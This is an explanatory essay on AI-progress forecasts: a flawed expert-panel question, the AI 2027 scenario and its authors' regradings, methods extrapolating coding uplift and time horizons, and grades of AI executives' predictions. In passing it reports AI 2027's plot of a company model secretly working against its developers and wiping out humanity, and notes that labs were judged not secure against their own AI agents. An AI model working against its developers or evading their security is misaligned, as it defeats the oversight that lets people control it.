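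Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that she expects to choose it anyway if progress is not. The institute scores the answer by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 86% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it does not, her best answer is 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. The institute would then have reported her as giving rapid progress a 35% chance. Her actual probability is (s − b) ÷ (a − b), where s is her answer, a is the share of the panel she expects to see rapid progress if it happens, and b is the share she expects to see it if it does not. Because a and b can vary from person to person, people with very different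 beliefs can give the same answer of 23%.

| Expected "rapid" votes if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" votes if it is not | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The vote share is guaranteed to equal the probability only in the first row, where the whole panel is sure to choose correctly. Bouchard's volcano example is the one case where the institute's reading works. Nearly every volcanologist in 2050 will agree on whether a given volcano has erupted, so under squared error, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 51%. Bouchard used the example to argue that the question was odd, because a predicted share of 51% makes no sense when nearly all the experts will agree. By contrast, the three scenarios for AI progress are loosely defined, and reasonable people will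 disagree about which of them came true.

It is also doubtful that the panelists did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted answering as if the institute wanted a probability. The data don't show how many others did the same, but if many did, 23% may be close to the experts' real belief.

The institute's researchers defended the design by saying they wanted a question they could score. In 2030 people may dispute which scenario came true, but the vote count will be clear. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that paying Bob to predict his colleagues' votes is still useful because it separates his opinion from theirs. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. A panelist who trusts the panel and thinks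 rapid progress is 50% likely gives the same answer as one who thinks the panel votes at random. titotal proposed asking directly for each person's probability and adding questions about the vote that the institute can score.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error has no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that it does not undermine the rest of the report. But this question was the closest the report came to a forecast of whether AI will transform the world by 2030, and it is no longer clear what the answer means.

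Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is the lowest choice, with no option for near-stagnation, and argued that this pushes every answer upwards. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Progress in programming has since counted against Bouchard's estimate. By March 2026 an AI could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The slow scenario also has robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes, and Bouchard could cite a Metaculus date of 2032 for those.

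The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on a panel vote, but in this case the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a probability. It is the probability of a vote, though, not of AGI itself, and the majority could recognise AGI years late or declare it too early. Nearly all of today's panelists will be dead by 2100, so a vote at the later dates would require someone to keep the panel going.

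### If progress is rapid

In its two latest published waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for forecasts conditional on the same scenarios. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers wave 9, from May and June. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

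An overall forecast would need the probability of each scenario, which the first wave's vote shares don't give. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 2% risk applies to every scenario without rapid progress. If the forecasters who produced the "23%" actually believed rapid progress had a 5% chance, the overall risk is 2.4%. If they believed it had a 46% chance, the overall risk is 5.7%.

Wave 10 ran in June and July and covered the possible benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a 10% chance to growth of 10% or more. At 5% growth an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. That would be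 extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% that Davidson called explosive. So most of these experts do not expect explosive growth in 2050, even if AI outcompetes every software engineer by 2030.

In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which led to a dispute over whether the order counted. Under the institute's rule it did not, because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question is still open.

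## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, within about a year, becomes far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar forecast in 2021 that ran to 2026. His co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier forecast had held up well, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. His team includes the superforecaster Eli Lifland.

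### The scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In 2025 AI agents are useful but unreliable, and OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 AI does much of the company's coding. Each model then helps build the next one faster, and the main milestones all fall in 2027.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | What the AI can do |
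|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | All the programming that the best engineers do, faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | All of AI research, including the choice of experiments |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | AI research, far better than the best human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Every mental task, far better than the best people |

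AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when the public learns that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds safer models, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

*AI 2027* describes a path close to what most of its authors considered the most likely timing, 2027 or 2028. Their medians were later, and they did not think the whole scenario was more likely than not to happen by the end of 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The two versions of their forecasting model had given medians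 of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland put his own at 2030 because he suspected the model was missing something.

One reader argued that the scenario was probably faster than even the authors' true mode. Kokotajlo had described building it by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and that procedure gives dates that are too early. For example, a project might have four steps, each of which most likely takes two months but sometimes takes much longer, so that the average is four. A scenario in which every step takes its most likely time lasts eight months. But if the steps' durations are independent and follow a gamma distribution, the most likely total is 14 months, because at least one step will probably take much longer than two.

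### The pace multiplier

AI 2027 included many numerical predictions so that its authors could later compare real progress with the scenario. They express the result as a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or roughly 0.33. Because the scenario gives only a month, this figure is rough, and counting to the end of June instead of the beginning raises it to nearly 0.5.

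If a target has not been reached, a scorer can compare the predicted and actual gains instead of the dates. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

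| Area | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Far behind on SWE-bench Verified |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve first published |
| Revenue | Slightly ahead: OpenAI reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario |
| Company valuations | Behind |
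| Speed-up of AI software research by AI | Behind: the authors' estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, though probably nobody had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 |

Like AI 2027, forecasters in an open survey that year overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted a best score of 88% by the end of December, and the actual best was 81%.

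The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged their 15 numerical predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because computing power then made up nearly half of the total. The authors preferred averaging by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, but the choice changes when the superhuman coder would arrive. The scenario has it arriving after 23 months. At 65% of that pace it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 84% after 27 months, in July 2027.

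The authors calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

They also went through the text sentence by sentence and judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. Companies had struggled to find users for the personal assistants they advertised, while coding agents had spread quickly. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors put the real lead among American companies at two months or less. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They left that prediction undecided after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", because users had partly provoked the remark.

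### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, would arrive in mid-2027.

The two gradings covered different predictions. In August the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. They also left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data, and began to grade publicly available AI and AI inside the companies separately. The removals took out one of the worst results (SWE-bench Verified) and some of the best (the computing predictions), so the changes were not plainly self-serving. Still, the rise from 65% doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

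AI 2027's largest miss was its forecast of public attention to AI. The authors had chosen a particular survey to measure it, and that survey showed no increase, although they thought people were obviously paying more attention than a year before. Critics on a forum replied that the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI, and that the survey was the better guide. One author conceded that readers should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions. Another suggestion was to drop the item, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

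The scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also wrong. The Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority in that chapter, but the authors saw no sign of this. They were about right on the gap between the best American and Chinese models, predicting six months and measuring about seven. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff by then, but they judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI met that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

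*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, scored the forecast more favorably than its own authors did, even though authors may be lenient when they grade themselves. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which implies progress at about 0.8 times the forecast pace. It acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

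The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the mix of measures in the February grading, arguing that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The authors estimated that the speed-up of research by AI had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and in the scenario that speed-up drives everything that happens in 2027. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and that revenue measures usefulness in the real world. The reply has some force, but revenue measures what customers will pay for AI and is weak evidence of whether AI can run a research programme. The 17% figure is also low partly because the authors had reduced their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. From that lower start, the speed-up could have grown as fast as predicted and still fallen short of the scenario.

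### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2032 by the end of 2024. Over the nine months after AI 2027 came out, both moved their dates later, and then they moved them earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
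| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland revised his forecast in July 2025 after corrections to the group's model and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. He revised it again in November because of early results from the model's replacement, the AI Futures Model, which the group published in December.

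The model's main output is the date of the Automated Coder. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the change, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling accounts for about six months of his shift of roughly a year and a half.

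In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast for the first time. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Newspapers reported the January 2026 forecasts badly. The Guardian's headline announced that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's story to Romanian readers, had autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project identified three errors:

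- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a new forecast based on median values.
- The same four took the dates shown by default on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's settings.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, though a reader of these stories would have thought he had moved his date by up to seven. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

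### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Model follows the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. To predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, the authors estimate how much effective compute it would need. At first they based this estimate only on time horizons. In August 2026 they added two other methods, based on coding uplift and on revenue.

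Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate the excess over 1. In their simplest version the excess doubles at a steady rate:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

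The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 1.04 today | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

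The last row uses the figure that the full model implies. The authors chose 20 for the simple version because companies can't use AI on coding as efficiently as the full model assumes. They prefer this method because the uplift needed for an Automated Coder is clearer than the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and because they expect the excess to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizons do. The date depends only weakly on the uplift needed, and much more on today's uplift and its doubling time, which are hard to measure.

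In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the work and speeds up research. This is partly why Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier than the date given by the simple calculation.

### How much AI helps programmers now

METR has measured how AI affects developers' speed in randomised trials. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later trial found a speedup factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once,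 so the time spent on a single task no longer measures how much they get done.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures. The uplift was 1.25 in a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4 in an April 2026 survey about Mythos Preview. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

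They argue that a constant bias among Anthropic's staff would leave the doubling time unchanged, which is true if staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor. But the first survey covered about thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and used the median answer, while the second used a geometric mean. A reader of the February grading pointed out that staff reports for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. METR's first trial also showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

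Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by measuring code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This implies a smaller increase in research output, because coding is only part of the job. If research output rose with the cube root of code, for example, it would double. Kwa found an uplift of more than 2 for researchers under each of several standard economic models, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is a large assumption, since AI can easily produce long-winded code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

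An uplift of 2 today is a reasonable guess that falls between the results of the trials and the surveys. But the data would also fit 1.2 or 4, and changing the uplift from one to the other shifts the forecast date by 20 months.

### Time horizons and revenue

One way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive is to choose a task length it could handle and estimate when AI's time horizon will reach that length. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the chosen length is a year of human work, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about 9.3 times, which would take until June 2029 at four months per doubling.

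But the authors expect each doubling of the time horizon to come sooner than the one before. They argue that a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 25 months, in June 2028, and becomes infinite after 40 months.

In 2025 the blogger titotal wrote a long critique centred on this curve, which the authors were then using in the scenario's original model. All the doublings on such a curve, however many there are, together take no more than ten times as long as the first. An AI that could handle one-second tasks today would therefore be able to handle tasks of any length within 40 months, so the starting point, the part that METR measures, hardly matters. titotal thought the authors had little evidence for such a curve. He also showed that a graph they had posted on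 social media, supposedly of the model's path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, did not match the model's usual output.

The authors agreed about the graph and apologised. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, which was about how far the companies' internal models were ahead of public ones. titotal had also criticised a curve in the model that was fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, using a guessed maximum score. The authors admitted that they had guessed the maximum, but preferred this to leaving out the curve. They later wrote that the time horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about the acceleration and it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

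The faulty graph is also why the February grading has two results for time horizons. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the posted curve, but slightly ahead of a typical run of the same model. The second comparison is the fairer test of the model, but the authors chose it after they knew the results.

Time horizons have kept growing quickly. The earlier seven-month doubling time meant growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported early in the year that growth had risen to about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder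 tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability, tested each curve on data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures.

Even so, time horizons are behind the scenario. In the original model, the 80% horizon reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026 if progress keeps to the pace of *AI 2027*. The best public models have a horizon of 27 hours, and only at a 50% success rate. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the companies have stronger unreleased models.

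The figures also vary widely with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The author had expected the first figure to be only about four times. Naam, who compared these curves with company data, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

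OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own research. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore only two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam is right about the level, but the horizon grew quickly. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points, while the rate rose by 22 or 23 points between March and October. So the length of task that agents could do at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months, which is close to METR's trend. Naam found much slower growth at an 80% success rate, which requires more reliable agents.

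Revenue is easier to observe than uplift or horizons. The authors relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. They also have to guess how much a company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. If that guess is too low by a factor of ten, the forecast date is 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

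The authors gave most weight to the uplift method. All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs to all three. They acknowledge a possible bias towards confirming their earlier views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his values for it. Lifland and Halstead also made their own forecasts later than the model's, mainly because they worried about mistakes they had not found. Halstead's result from the model was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

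### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues responded five days later. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Covering 24 months of the scenario in 19 means moving at about 1.26 times its pace. A related measure had been at 17% in February. Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. If half of progress comes from having more chips, for example, AI must have made the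 other half 2.4 times as fast.

The authors' model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the earliest dates. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

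| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
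| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these six results rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's study of the company, so they should not be counted as six independent confirmations. The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the authors discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, so it rests on the small fraction of runs that happened to be right, from a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They had found no firm explanation for the model's error when they published, and they warned that the rushed post might contain other mistakes.

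Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed this evidence from METR's published study because the company thought it could help competitors. One sceptic wrote that the study "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, was alarmed by the findings but called for far more and better evidence. Critics had already questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

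In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the evidence for acceleration comes partly from unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the old rate. He accepts METR's conclusion, but thinks that people who changed their minds because of it had ignored what the companies were already saying. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

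## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies usually name a year in an interview or essay, often without giving a probability or defining what they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes a range of dates and the inputs behind them.

### What they forecast

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given the most detailed forecast. In March 2025 he said that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Such AI could do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He was 70% or 80% confident in this forecast.

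In the same month Anthropic gave an earlier date, late 2026 or early 2027, for what it calls powerful AI. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, quotes the company's definition. Powerful AI would have:

- intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work uses
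- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks
- the ability to interface with the physical world.

A reader of the list pointed out that an AI could meet the definition without making Nobel-level discoveries, because those take years of work and the definition covers only tasks that take weeks at most.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He also said that AGI, a term he has called sloppy, would probably arrive before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029. In October 2025 he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).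 The 2028 system is supposed to handle entire research projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says AGI must be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, for example by coming up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. In January 2025 he thought this was probably three to five years away. In March he said AGI was five to ten years away, and in early 2026 he said maybe within five. All three ranges include 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't pass his test, because he asked for a new conjecture of that quality rather than a proof of an old one.

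Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". He defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything".

### Grades so far

In the table, a forecast is late if the event happened after the date given, and wrong if the date has passed and the event still hasn't happened. Some of the wrong forecasts may therefore turn out to be late.

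| Forecast | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, everywhere | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, at Anthropic | September 2025 | Late |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Too vague to grade |
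| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own definition |
| OpenAI: AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Correct, but far too cautious |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open |

Musk's definition is ambiguous, but he presumably meant better than every person at everything, since computers have been better than every person at some things, such as chess, for decades. AI is still some way from that even in its strongest field. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test on 127 moments in research sessions when a human researcher had chosen a good next step. The AI models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. jessicata graded Musk's 2024 forecast "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it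 hard to evaluate.

Altman's forecast about agents had some support by the end of 2025. Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code that year, when its model Claude started to run code itself instead of only suggesting it. But AI assisted less than 6% of American work at the end of the year, and companies had struggled to find users for their personal assistants. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as missed. That seems too definite, since Altman said only that it "may" happen and didn't specify how many companies would be affected or by how much.

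OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, by contrast, was too cautious. In 2025 the company expected AI to be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

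Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI has a few months left to come true. AI has arguably reached the Nobel level in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it can match Nobel laureates in most other disciplines. Public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, well short of the weeks-long tasks that the forecast describes.

### Whose code, and how measured?

Amodei made his best-known forecast while answering a question about jobs. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may be" writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and check that the design was secure. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

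The outcome depends heavily on both.

| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | Before late February 2025 | Low single digits |
| The same, by an outside estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
| The same, by Anthropic's count | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| All Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments | Spring 2026 | 90% or more |
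| Google's new code | October 2024 | 25% |
| Google's new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google's new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code by professional developers worldwide, fully written by agents | May–July 2026 | About 47% |

The October 2025 estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. AI's share of merged lines had reached 90% on a minority of teams. Its share of all useful code across the company, including scripts run once and thrown away, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. But people who hear that AI writes 90% of the code usually think of code that goes into a product.

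That same month Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his own forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei answered that it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". News stories repeated the first answer. Redwood Research thought Amodei should have corrected them, and it advised readers not to rely on his unprepared remarks, even about simple facts.

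By January 2026 AI was writing more than 90% of some engineers' code by any count. Nolan (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months. In the spring Anthropic's finance chief said that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code. In June Anthropic explained that such figures include scripts and experimental code, and that Claude's share of merged lines was lower, at more than 80%.

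The stricter count may be too low, because Anthropic's system fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and other software generates some of the lines not credited to Claude. For example, if Claude wrote 81 of every 100 merged lines, other software generated 10 and people typed 9, Claude would have written 81 of the 90 lines written by a person or an AI, or 90%. Depending on the count, Anthropic plausibly reached the target between late 2025 and mid-2026, two to nine months after the deadline.

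Other companies report smaller shares of AI-written code than Anthropic. Google's CEO says AI generates 75% of the company's new code, subject to approval by engineers (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, lists claims of about 60% at Airbnb, 50% at Robinhood and 20% to 30% in some of Microsoft's projects, but warns that the companies don't all count the same thing.

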